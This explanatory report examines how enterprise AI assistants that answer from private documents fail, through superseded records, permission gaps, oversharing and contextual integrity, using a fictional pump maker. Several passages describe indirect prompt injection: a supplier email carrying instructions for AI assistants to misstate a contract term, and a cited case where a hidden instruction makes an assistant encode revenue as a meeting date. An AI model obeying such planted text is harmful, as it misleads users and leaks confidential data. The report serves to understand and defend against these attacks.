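# How AI assistants fail when they answer from a company's private documents

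## How an assistant answers from a company's own documents

The text used to train a language model seldom includes a company's contracts, minutes or mail. Companies therefore connect a model to their own files so that staff can ask questions in plain language and get written answers. Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT's company-knowledge feature work this way, and some firms build their own assistants. The organisation's archive is all the documents, messages and records that such an assistant can search.

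The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced in 2020. In the retrieval step, a search program finds relevant passages in the company's documents and gives them to the model, which then answers from them. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the method reduces both invented and outdated facts. But it also creates new ways to fail, because the assistant can disclose information the reader should not see, repeat a record that is out of date or contradicted, claim more than the documents support, or obey instructions that someone hid in a file.

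Hallam Pumps is a fictional manufacturer with 400 staff. One of its buyers wants to drop a castings supplier and asks the assistant how many days' notice the firm must give. Three documents in the archive mention a notice period. The 2023 purchasing policy set it at 30 days. An amendment from mid-2025, which is still in force, raised it to 45. A draft from early 2026 proposed 60, but the directors rejected it, so the right answer is 45 days.

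### From document to index

Most of the work happens before a user asks a question. A program called a connector reads from a file store, a mail system or a customer database and copies each item into the index, the searchable copy of the archive. According to Microsoft's *Connectors overview*, each copied item consists of its content, metadata such as the title and web address, and an access-control list, which records which people and groups may open it. The list has to be copied too, because the original system's access controls don't protect the copy in the index.

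The index can fall behind the original documents. Connectors check the source for changes periodically, at a frequency administrators can set, and until the next check the index may lack a new file or keep a deleted one. Microsoft says that its own products index mailbox content in near real time and changes to already indexed documents immediately, but add new documents on shared sites in a daily run. If Hallam's directors file an amendment at nine in the morning, the assistant may keep giving the old figure until the next day, even if the model makes no error.

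An assistant can also fetch material live instead of copying it in advance. The connectors described in Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* fetch it from an outside service under the asker's own login, and that service applies its own permissions. This removes the lag that comes with copying. Microsoft recommends live fetching for sensitive or fast-changing sources and copying for broad coverage, so one assistant may well use both.

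After a document is added, software splits it into passages, often of a paragraph or two. A short passage can break off in the middle of a thought, but in a long one, as Mu and colleagues explain, the central point gets lost among others. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* (2026) reports that when a procedure runs across several passages, any one of them retrieved alone is often incomplete. For example, the word "rejected" is on the cover sheet of Hallam's draft and the 60 days are on page three, so a passage cut from page three looks like a rule in force.

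An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get lists that lie close together. That is why, in Microsoft's example, a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's work can also reach messages containing "excited" or "amazed". A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, *q* for the question and *p* for the passage:

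cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A high result means that two texts have similar subjects. It does not measure whether a text is true, approved or still in force, so all three of Hallam's documents on notice score high against the buyer's question.

### From question to answer

When the question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding too and looks for the nearest passages. Many company search systems also run a keyword search because, according to *RAGSmith* (2025), general-purpose embeddings cover a firm's acronyms and code names poorly. Permission filtering removes documents that the buyer may not open before they reach the model. A second model, the reranker, compares the question more closely with each remaining passage and reorders the passages, and the system keeps the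 best few.

In symbols, if *C* is the set of all passages and *q* is the question, the system picks a small subset *E* of *C*, and the model *G* produces the answer *a* = *G*(*q*, *E*). *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation* adds the condition that *G* use nothing outside *E*. Real assistants don't fully meet this condition. Mu and colleagues describe the answer as combining the retrieved passages with what the model learned in training, and Microsoft warns that Copilot may give a more general answer when it finds no relevant source.

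An answer is grounded when the passages in *E* support it, whether or not those passages are true or current. If *E* holds the 2023 policy but not the amendment, "30 days" is a fully grounded answer to the buyer. This can easily happen. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* notes that the top results tend to come in clusters of near-duplicates, so six copies of the old policy in six project folders could fill every place in *E*.

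The model writes its answer with citations. In *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises users the specific snippets behind each answer and a link to the original. Its current help page, *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, advises users to review any links before relying on the answer. *EvidenT* (2026) reports on a month-long pilot in which a company assistant produced claims that poorly matched the cited text and citations that were hard to verify.

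### When the model searches for itself

A single search works well when the answer is in one place, but poorly for a question like "Which suppliers could we drop before the end of March?", which requires both the list of contracts and the notice rule. In agentic search, the model runs several searches itself.

The simpler design plans all the searches in advance. In Microsoft's Azure AI Search, a model breaks the question and the conversation so far into smaller queries, which run at the same time. The service reranks each set of results, merges them and keeps the references for citation.

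In a fuller design, the model sees the result of each step before choosing whether to use another tool or answer. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Microsoft with four tools. One searches the whole archive, using up to five phrasings at once. Another finds words within a single document, a third opens up to 1,800 lines of it, and the fourth condenses the work so far when the accumulated text nears a set limit. The model averaged between four and five tool calls per question. After 15 rounds, the software forces it to answer from whatever it has found, which could push it to say more than its evidence supports.

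The loop performed far better than ordinary retrieval. On FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings that average roughly 140 pages, it answered 92% correctly, compared with 24% for the ordinary method and 94% for a model that was given the right page. On WixQA, a set of support questions over 6,221 help articles, the score for factual accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Suresh and colleagues also report a sixfold gain over a single search on BRIGHT, a test of finding the right long web page. That comparison overstates the loop's advantage, because the single search used Microsoft's own engine, which trades quality for speed and scored 8.4%. The best embedding model scored 27.8%, and the loop scored 49.6%.

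The loop requires more computing than a single search. It processed 2.6 times as much text on BRIGHT and 7.8 times as much on FinanceBench, so Suresh and colleagues send simple questions to ordinary retrieval. Their tests also largely do not cover Hallam's difficulty, because each FinanceBench question concerns a single document and the model never has to choose between a policy and its amendment.

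Searching in a loop might still help the buyer, since a model that has found notice periods of both 30 and 45 days can search again to learn which applies. OpenAI advertises this ability and says ChatGPT can also rank sources by recency and quality. Ranking by recency is risky at Hallam, where the newest document on notice periods is the rejected draft.

### How a private archive differs from the web

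Permissions vary from person to person in a company, so two colleagues can ask an assistant the same question and rightly get different answers. This means there is no single list of correct answers to check the assistant against. The permissions may also be wrong. Hallam's archive holds a memo about a planned restructuring that lists the jobs the firm intends to cut. Its author saved it in a folder open to all staff, so permission filtering will not keep it from any employee.

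Old versions of documents stay in a company's files because nobody is responsible for deleting them, and people copy policies into project folders and forget about them. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) found in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* that company documents are also closer to one another in meaning than web pages are. This makes it harder for a search program to tell the right document from similar ones. Jargon adds to the difficulty, because a project's code name may be the only word that identifies the right file, and the public text a model learned from probably never used the name in that sense.

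Some of the text in the archive comes from outside the company. Microsoft indexes its users' mailboxes automatically, so anyone with an employee's address can add text by sending an email. Hallam's castings supplier has emailed a price quotation with an extra paragraph that instructs AI assistants to tell anyone who asks that the supplier's contract cannot end before 2028.

Readers often have no other source to check an answer against. Anyone can check an answer about a published law against other sources, but Hallam's notice period appears only in Hallam's archive, and the buyer turned to the assistant to avoid searching there.

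### Whose wishes count

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment, the fit between an AI system's conduct and what people want from it, as a relation among the assistant, the user, the developer and society, rather than between one assistant and one person. Any of the four can gain at another's expense, for instance when a developer uses the assistant to manipulate the user. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that unequal information can lead to bad results even when the parties' aims agree. This often happens with company assistants. The buyer and the firm both want the correct notice period, but neither can see which passages the search left out.

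When an assistant answers from a company's documents, several groups have different interests in the answer. The person asking wants it to be quick and complete. The employer wants the work done and its confidences kept. Employees who write documents have particular readers in mind, and someone who circulated a draft to five colleagues may not want the assistant to quote it to 400. People described in the documents, such as those whose jobs appear in a restructuring memo, have a stake in who learns of it and how, even if they never use the assistant. The answer can also affect people who receive it secondhand. If a buyer forwards the answer "30 days" to a supplier, the supplier will act on it without having seen any source.

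A person can have an interest at stake without having authority over the assistant. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says the model should treat the business that deploys it roughly as a trusted employer and give users somewhat less latitude. The model should treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not as commands it must follow. It should still consider the wellbeing of people who have no authority to direct it. On this view, the assistant doesn't have to obey the supplier's email, but it should consider how its answer affects the staff in the memo.

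None of this determines how much weight to give each interest. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on the law of agency, which has long dealt with agents whose principals (the people they act for) have conflicting interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) draws attention to the developer, whose choices continue to shape what users receive even when the assistant serves them well at a given moment. A vendor's decision to rank by recency is one such choice, and the buyer at Hallam had no part in it.

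### What counts as a failure

A failure is an answer that departs from what the organisation would want on reflection, knowing what the documents were, who was asking and whom the answer would affect. Anthropic applies a similar test to reliance on its models, which it accepts where a person "would endorse [it] on reflection". The definition uses the organisation's wishes rather than the asker's because the organisation deployed the assistant and is responsible for the results, and because askers sometimes want things they should not have. A weakness of this definition is that an organisation may, even after full reflection, want an answer that wrongs the people in its files. The definition would not count that answer as a failure, even if the law forbids it.

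A true answer can be a failure, for example if it reveals the restructuring. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines disclosure as the release or reconstruction of protected content beyond what policy permits. An answer that lets the buyer work out which posts will be cut is therefore also disclosure, even if it quotes nothing. A refusal can be a failure too, if the documents settle the question and the asker is entitled to know.

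Xu and colleagues trace six stages, from the source documents through indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly and generation to delivery, and a wrong answer can originate at any of them. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the buyer "30 days". If the model received the amendment but did not use it, the fault is in the model. If the amendment was missing from the index, or ranked below six copies of the old policy in the search results, the fault is in the index or the search. A wrong entry in an access-control list may also have kept the amendment from the buyer. Or Hallam's own staff may never have filed it, in which case a better model would not help. The passages that the model received show whether to check the model first or an earlier stage.

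Hallam's five documents can each cause a failure:

- The 2023 policy (30 days) can lead the assistant to repeat a superseded rule, one that a later or higher-ranking document has replaced.
- The mid-2025 amendment (45 days, in force) can produce a conflict, in which two retrieved documents support incompatible answers to the same question, and the assistant may pick the wrong one.
- The rejected 2026 draft (60 days) can lead the assistant to claim more than the documents support, by presenting a proposal as a rule.
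- The restructuring memo, open to all staff, can lead the assistant to disclose the planned cuts to people whom its author never meant to tell.
- The supplier's email can cause an indirect prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions in a document as if its user had given them.

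## Permission to read: what access rules guarantee and where they break

Companies already control who can open each file, and the first defence against disclosure is to make the assistant apply the same controls. At Hallam, only the personnel department can open the payroll file. If the buyer asks what the foundry manager earns, the assistant should answer exactly as it would if the file did not exist.

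### The rule

Let *D* be the archive and *D*(*u*) the part of it that user *u* may open. Write *A*(*u*, *q*, *D*) for the answer that *u* gets to question *q*. The access rule is that for any question and any two archives *D* and *D*′,

if *D*(*u*) = *D*′(*u*), then *A*(*u*, *q*, *D*) = *A*(*u*, *q*, *D*′)

An answer to *u* may depend only on documents that *u* is allowed to open, so adding, deleting or rewriting any other document must leave the answer unchanged. Computer scientists call this property non-interference. Because a model generates text partly at random, "unchanged" means that every possible answer keeps the same probability.

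The rule forbids a locked file from affecting the answer in any way, not just from being quoted. If the assistant tells the buyer that it found a payroll file but cannot show it, it has broken the rule, because it would have answered differently if the file didn't exist. Because the rule is this strict, a tester can check it by changing a locked file and comparing the answers.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, give a condition that engineers can build directly. The system may retrieve a document *d* only if its relevance to the question exceeds a threshold θ and the policy *P* permits the user to read it:

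relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit

This keeps locked documents out of *E*, the set of passages the model receives. It guarantees the full rule only if locked documents also don't affect which permitted ones the search returns, and the model didn't learn the locked ones in training. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) describes a design that meets the training condition. Developers train the model only on public data, and when someone asks a question, the system retrieves only private documents that person is permitted to read.

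The rule does not require a document to be true, current or shared with the right people, so an assistant can reveal the restructuring memo to any employee and still comply.

### Three ways to enforce it

Search programs rank passages by relevance, and the most relevant passage may well be in a file the user isn't allowed to read. When Arceo and Narsing ran searches without a permission check on a system shared by several tenants (separate departments or customers), between 98 and 100% of their probes returned another tenant's data. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested an assistant's stored memory and found forbidden items in 82% of the 100,000 contexts that an unrestricted search put together for the model.

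The safest place for the permission check is inside the database, which then ranks only what the asker may open. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared this method with a common alternative, filtering in separate application code. They used 50,000 documents divided among 20 tenants and simulated the kinds of bugs programmers introduce into such code. The application filter leaked in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%), and row-level filtering in the database leaked in none. The 0.2% depends on which bugs they chose to simulate, so it does not estimate how often real assistants leak. The zero follows largely from the design, because database filtering does not rely on the code that contained the simulated bugs.

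Even so, the query that Budigi and Sirigiri print includes the permission test as an ordinary condition, which a programmer could forget to write. A row-level security policy avoids this problem because administrators attach it to the table and the database applies it to every query. The filter did not slow the search. Queries restricted by tenant and category took a median of 0.46 milliseconds, compared with 1.77 for the split system. Budigi and Sirigiri concede, however, that one such database is not enough for archives of hundreds of millions of documents. They would move older documents to a specialised store, which would probably bring back the application filter they criticise.

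A second method searches everything first and checks permissions afterwards. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation for an open-source permission service, describes two ways to do this. The software can check each candidate document in turn, or it can fetch the full list of documents the user can read and keep only the candidates on that list. This method works with almost any search engine, but it can leave the model with too few passages. To compensate, a system that needs *k* passages can fetch α times as many and keep the best *k* that pass. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) shows that the system still falls short whenever the locked share of the fetched passages exceeds 1 − 1/α. With *k* = 5 and α = 4, the system fetches 20 passages and falls short if more than 15 are locked. Locked documents cluster by subject, so a foreman's question about sick pay could match hundreds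 of locked personnel files and exceed that limit, even if an average question never does.

Such a shortfall breaks the access rule even though no locked passage reaches the model. If the personnel department deleted those files, the foreman would get five passages instead of two, and probably a different answer. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) shows that in widely used databases that filter after the query, hidden records also affect response times or relevance scores enough for an insider to reconstruct some of their contents. PostgreSQL, the database in Budigi and Sirigiri's test, is one of these, because it sometimes runs part of a query before the permission test to save time. An employee who can only type questions to an assistant has much less opportunity to do this than one who can write database queries.

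Two tests of filtering after search gave very different results, probably because one counted passages that the search fetched and the other counted only those that reached the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, cite an experiment by Rohith Namboothiri in which the method exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* also tested filtering after search, and none of the contexts passed to the model contained a forbidden item. A passage that the search has fetched is already in the application's memory, and perhaps in its logs, even if a filter removes it before the model reads it. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), a guide by engineers who built such a system for a customer, warns against filtering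 after retrieval for this reason.

In the third method, a language model judges whether a request suits the asker's role. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tested such a system in *ARBITER*. The model screens the question before the search and the answer after it. Real company data is rarely available for research, so they used 603 spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, each restricted to certain classes of character. A wizard could ask about Fireball, for example, but not about Cure Wounds. The system was supposed to block 261 of the 389 test questions.

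With the best of four models, ARBITER made the right decision 85% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision (the share of blocked requests that should have been blocked) with recall (the share of forbidden requests that were blocked). A static filter, which matched the asker's role against each document's tags, scored between 0.93 and 0.94.

The seemingly small gap between ARBITER and the static filter consists mostly of leaks. The published precision and recall imply that ARBITER let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden requests, while the static filter with the same model let through about five. Each wrongly refused roughly a quarter of the permitted requests. The comparison probably also understates how well a static filter would work for a company, because some of the filter's errors arose when the model answered without any document, using game rules it knew from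 training. It could not do that with Hallam's payroll. Lorenzo and colleagues chose small models that a firm can run on its own machines, and a current frontier model would probably judge requests better.

When a language model decides who may see a document, the wording of the request can sway its decision, even if the model's judgment improves. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that no language model should make this decision. It proposes putting a fixed gate in front of the model that applies a policy written by an accountable authority and never reads the text of the request.

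### Late permissions and deleted files

A filter inside the index relies on copied access lists, which can lag behind the originals just as the copied documents can. In the system that Microsoft's engineers describe, someone who lost access to a document could still get its content from the assistant until the next indexing run. Suppose Hallam's index updates at midnight, and a personnel officer moves to the sales team at nine in the morning and loses access to the payroll file. If the file's access list had included the officer by name, the assistant will keep answering the officer's questions about pay for another 15 hours.

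The delay can be shorter if access came through a group. The engineers' index stores the groups that may read each file, and every query includes the asker's groups. Removing the officer from the personnel group can therefore take effect without waiting for midnight. For other changes, the engineers recommend more frequent runs for sensitive files, or an automatic update whenever a permission changes. Their customer accepted a limited delay. Budigi and Sirigiri's single database removes a lag of 3.54 milliseconds between two stores, but a permission change can still take hours to reach that database.

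*Bounded Provisional Visibility* describes the trade-off between checking permissions after the search and filtering by them in the index. A check after the search can consult the authoritative record, so it catches a revocation quickly, but it may leave too few passages. A filter in the index returns a full set, but it is only as current as the index. A company can filter in the index and then check the few surviving passages against the source. The remaining errors are mostly safe, because they delay a document for an employee who has just gained access rather than show it to one who has lost access.

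Users can also keep getting answers from documents they no longer have permission to read if they continue an old conversation. Arceo and Narsing point out that an assistant carries passages forward from one turn to the next, often without checking the user's permissions again, so the personnel officer might continue yesterday's chat about pay after losing access. Their design checks authorisation at every turn. They also warn about assistants that call other programs under their own account instead of the asker's, since that account may have access to documents the asker cannot open.

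Vector databases, which hold the embeddings, can also retain deleted data, because they often only mark a deleted item so that searches skip it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) examined three of these databases. They read deleted embeddings back from the storage of two and inferred from disk use that the third kept them as well. They then used a model to turn embeddings back into approximate text. From 98 deleted Wikipedia biographies, it recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these might have come from similar live records, so the researchers also tested 50 deleted records whose details appeared nowhere else in the data. The model recovered identifying details from nine.

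How well reconstruction works depends heavily on the kind of text. It almost completely failed on real intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand, and Hallam's jargon might give similar protection until someone trains a better model. Nobody could use the method by asking the assistant questions, because it requires the raw storage files or a backup. The access rule covers only the assistant's answers, so it does not address this leak.

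*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that controls on the original text do not protect the embedding, which needs its own access controls. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when the data is deleted. In their tests, this reduced recovery of personal details to zero and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. It works only if the key is permanently erased, and they found that an ordinary database deletion can leave it recoverable.

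### The Copilot Chat label error

Microsoft's customers can label a message or file as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label, whoever asks. In early 2026 the policy failed for some email. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's 3 February service notice, which attributes the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and by 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix.

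In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that Copilot Chat could return emails labelled confidential that a user had written and that were in that user's own folders. The company said the error gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see, which would mean it did not let one employee see another's private emails.

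The access rule therefore held, but the label policy failed. That policy should keep every labelled document out of *E*, even when the asker is allowed to open it. A company can have good reasons for this extra restriction. For example, a summary of a confidential email may not carry the email's label, and the asker could paste it into a message to anyone.

Office365ITPros notes that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so that folder is an obvious one to test before release. After the fix, the site tested the policy by asking Copilot about a labelled message on an invented Project Bunny. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. That reply was harmless because the asker had written the message. The same reply to a colleague without access would have broken the access rule by revealing that the message existed.

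### Everyone who receives the answer

The access rule protects documents from the person who asks, but other people often read the answer. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, argue that the rule should cover them too. They call this participant-aware access control. Their argument has five premises:

1. Anything the model reads can end up in what it writes, even if only as a paraphrase or a hint.
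2. What it writes often goes to people besides the asker, such as the recipient of an email or the co-authors of a report.
3. Those people may have no right to some of the documents that the asker can open.
4. No inspection of the text can reliably separate proper disclosures from improper ones, because the same sentence may be fine for one reader and wrong for another.
5. Access lists already record who may read what, and software can check them with certainty.

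They conclude that everyone who receives the output must have permission to read everything the assistant uses. If *R* is the set of those people, including the asker, then *E* may contain only documents that belong to *D*(*r*) for every *r* in *R*.

Other sources support the first two premises. Arceo and Narsing likewise assume that a model may leak anything it receives. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI agents serve shared workspaces authorization must follow the audience* describes the same gap in group settings, where software checks permission when it retrieves a document but not when it shows the result to several people.

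The fourth premise is more open to dispute. Bhatt and colleagues support it with an example in which a hidden instruction in an email leads the assistant to encode revenue of $7 million as a proposal to meet on 7 May. A filter that looks for financial figures would miss this, and so would the employee who approves the draft. For accidental leaks, it seems reasonable to reply that a filter which stops nearly all of them is good enough, since employees also reveal things by mistake. That reply seems much weaker when an attacker can keep sending emails until one works.

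The third premise also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because someone who has no right to open a document may still have a right to learn a fact in it. Employees pass on such facts every day as part of their work. Bhatt and colleagues allow for this by letting the assistant use a restricted document if a person reviews each draft and explicitly agrees to the use. If the assistant sends messages by itself, it must leave the document out.

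An exchange at Hallam shows the difference. The castings supplier's sales manager emails the buyer to propose a meeting next week and ask how much notice Hallam gives when it ends a contract. The buyer asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches with the buyer's permissions and finds earlier emails between the buyer and the sales manager, the amendment that sets the notice period, and a private note comparing two replacement foundries. It writes that Hallam gives 45 days' notice and that the buyer can meet on Thursday, after visits to two other foundries. Every statement in the draft is true, the buyer was entitled to read every source, and nobody attacked the system. But if the buyer sends the draft without reading it closely, the supplier will learn that Hallam is looking for a replacement.

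With participant-aware control, the assistant starts from the earlier emails, which both people already have. It then asks the buyer whether it may use the amendment and, separately, the note. The buyer allows the amendment but not the note, so the reply gives the notice period without mentioning the other foundries. If the assistant were sending replies by itself, it would have to leave out both documents, and the supplier's question would go unanswered.

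The assistant has to check permission for each source before it writes, because approving a finished draft did not prevent the leak in the 7 May example. Hallam's access lists have no entries for outsiders, so the software must treat messages the supplier has already sent or received as open to the supplier. Otherwise the assistant would have no sources to use.

### Models trained on company documents

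Some companies fine-tune a model, continuing its training on their own documents so that it learns their terms and procedures. Permission filtering cannot then protect those documents, because the model can repeat their contents without retrieving them. Bhatt and colleagues describe an employee outside the personnel department who learns about pay policies from a model trained on them, perhaps by accident and perhaps only in paraphrase.

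Differential privacy is a method of training that limits how much any single record can influence the model. It protects individual records, but knowledge of what a firm pays its staff is spread across many related records. Hiding all of them would arguably make the model too poor to be useful.

Their solution is to apply the same principle to training: a user may have a fine-tuned model only if that user may open every document it was trained on. Suppose Hallam has three departments and four sets of documents:

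| Documents | Purchasing | Engineering | Personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | may open | may open | may open |
| Casting specifications | may open | may open | no access |
| Supplier contracts | may open | no access | no access |
| Payroll | no access | no access | may open |

Nobody may use a model trained on all four documents. A model for all three departments can be trained only on the handbook. A model for purchasing and engineering can also be trained on the specifications, and one for purchasing alone can be trained on the contracts as well. In each permitted combination, every chosen department may open every chosen document, which mathematicians call a biclique.

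One way to choose among the combinations is to count the pairs of department and document that each covers. The model for purchasing and engineering covers four pairs, while the company-wide model and the one for purchasing alone cover three each. Finding the combination that covers the most pairs is computationally hard in a big company, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. They take each document's access list as a candidate group of users, collect every document open to the whole group, and then add any other users who can open all of those documents. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning. Because the count treats all documents as equally valuable, the combination with the most pairs is the wrong choice if Hallam wants a model that can answer questions about supplier contracts. Bhatt and colleagues suggest extending the method to give more weight to the more important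 users and documents.

When a fine-tuned model also retrieves documents, every participant must have permission to access both the model and the documents. Outsiders will rarely have access to any of a company's own models, so when one takes part, the assistant has to use a general model instead. *Privacy Conductor* mentions another approach, in which developers train a separate add-on to the model for each access domain.

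### Lost usefulness, changing permissions and wrong lists

Strict filtering appears to make the assistant more useful, not less, when one person is asking. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, checking permission before ranking found about 30 percentage points more of the relevant permitted items than unrestricted search did, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. Filtering after search did equally well, but only because the test never included enough forbidden items to use up its list of 20 candidates.

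Those figures measure how well the system finds documents its audience may read, but they leave out the value of the documents it must ignore, which is the main drawback of participant-aware control. Each additional reader can only shrink the set of usable documents. An answer posted to all 400 of Hallam's staff could draw only on files open to all of them, and adding one contractor to the channel might rule out most of those files. Requests for consent would make some of the excluded documents usable again, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

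Permission changes are harder to handle with fine-tuned models than with retrieval. If Hallam restricts the casting specifications to purchasing, an updated index can block engineers from them the same day. Removing the specifications from a model trained on them is harder, so Hallam must either take the model away from the engineers or train a new one. Shared answers have a similar problem, since someone who joins a channel next month may be able to read everything the assistant has posted there. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a system has to stay secure through such changes and leave this to future work.

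The access lists may also be wrong, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. A list that is too narrow can hide the amendment from the buyer, and one that is too wide lets the restructuring memo through every check described above, including the participant-aware one. Even a few mistakes can matter. Liu and colleagues cite a study of a system that also follows links between documents, whose defences remained vulnerable when 5 to 10% of the documents' labels were wrong.

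Lorenzo and colleagues built ARBITER partly because fixed classifications take a lot of work to update and are never perfect. A company could use a model's judgement and keep the certainty of its access lists by letting the model remove passages that have passed the permission filter, but never add any. The model's mistakes would then make some answers less useful, but would not expose files the user isn't allowed to read. Such a model might hold back the restructuring memo, but it would have to work out whom the author meant to tell, which the access list does not record.

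## Readable but not meant to be shared

Hallam's restructuring memo sits in a folder that all 400 employees can open. Suppose the buyer asks the assistant about next year's plans, and it answers with the list of jobs that will go. The assistant has obeyed the access rule, and some would say that it has therefore leaked nothing. That argument has four premises:

1. The assistant shows people only what they may already open.
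2. People could have read anything they may open without the assistant.
3. If people may open a document, the company is content for them to know what it says.
4. A leak happens only when people learn something they could not otherwise have read, or something the company did not want them to know.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Microsoft says the first is true of Copilot but does not draw the conclusion. Its deployment guide calls oversharing one of the most common risks when organisations introduce the product.

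The memo makes the third premise false because its author never meant to tell the whole staff, who were given access by mistake. This is called oversharing, which means that a document is open to more people than its owner intended. Microsoft also uses the term more broadly, to mean that employees have access to more than their jobs require. A sales presentation that its author meant to share with everyone would be overshared in the broader sense, though nobody would mind if the assistant quoted it.

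Microsoft blames most oversharing on settings, such as sites open to the whole organisation and sharing links that give everyone access by default. Access also builds up as people change jobs within a company. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes how employees keep their old access "for a while" and the IT department then loses track of it.

The available figures come from companies that sell products to address the problem. *It only sees your slice* cites a 2026 report in which the vendor Concentric AI estimated that 16% of business-critical data was overshared, or about 802,000 files per organisation. That figure depends on what the vendor counts as critical and as overshared. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by CoreView, which sells management software for Microsoft 365. Two-thirds of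 the organisations surveyed had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. The survey measures security leaders' concern and doesn't show how often data leaks.

### When finding a file took effort

The second premise is true of the memo, but it leaves out how much easier the assistant made the memo to find. Without the assistant, the buyer would have had to suspect that the memo existed, guess where it was and look for it.

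John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, describes a comedy sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help with her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests she plan around losing her job in February. Microsoft has presented customers with nearly the same example, in which a question about the organisation's structure brings up a confidential reorganisation. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that the firm had seen many real cases, though he gave no number.

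Bargury's explanation is that the people who built permission systems counted on effort to deter the overly curious, and an AI agent does not get tired. The sketch suggests that the agent also removes the protection effort gave against people who, like Brenda, weren't curious at all. Most of the staff would never have thought to look for badly filed documents, so they didn't see them.

People usually reply that the permissions are at fault, and they are largely right. Any employee who took the time to look could have found Hallam's memo, and switching the assistant off would leave it just as exposed to someone determined. Correcting the folder's permissions protects the memo from both the assistant and prying employees.

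But the reply is about blame, and Hallam still has to decide what to do on the day it turns the assistant on. If Hallam turns it on before correcting document permissions, a small risk becomes a large one, and Hallam is responsible for both the permissions and the timing. Even after a clean-up, staff will keep saving files in the wrong places. Some information also causes harm when every permission is right, because people who are allowed to open a document should receive its contents only for some purposes.

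### Contextual integrity

The theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, explains such cases. It holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. The theory describes each flow by five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes, for example in confidence or for a particular purpose). If any of the five departs from the norms, the flow is improper.

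Imagine a machinist at Hallam tells the foundry manager about a back operation so that the manager can arrange lighter duties. The manager keeps a note of it. Later the manager asks the assistant for help with two tasks, and it uses the note for both.

| Parameter | Planning the rota | Choosing whom to promote |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The machinist | The machinist |
| Sender | The assistant, from the manager's note | The assistant, from the manager's note |
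| Recipient | The foundry manager | The foundry manager |
| Type of information | Recovery from an operation | Recovery from an operation |
| Transmission principle | Used to arrange lighter duties, as the machinist wished | Used to compare candidates, which the machinist never agreed to |

The same person reads the same file in both cases, but only the first use is proper. An access list doesn't capture this difference because it records only who may open which document. With the memo, the difference is who receives it. The personnel director and the buyer can both open it, but the director needs it to prepare for the cuts, while the buyer has no role in them.

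Whether information is appropriate to share is also a separate question from how sensitive it is. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) cites a survey in which consumers rated bank account numbers among the most sensitive information, but a payroll clerk needs them to pay anyone. A filter that blocked whatever looked sensitive would stop the clerk from working, and it might still let through a remark about "reduced duties" that harms the machinist's chance of promotion.

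To apply the theory, someone has to supply the norms. *Privacy Conductor* gives the example of HIPAA, the American law on health records, which limits who can see a patient's file but might not settle which nurse in a clinic should see it. At Hallam, two sensible managers could disagree over whether the deputy who covers the foundry at weekends should know about the operation.

### CI-Work: 125 messages at the office

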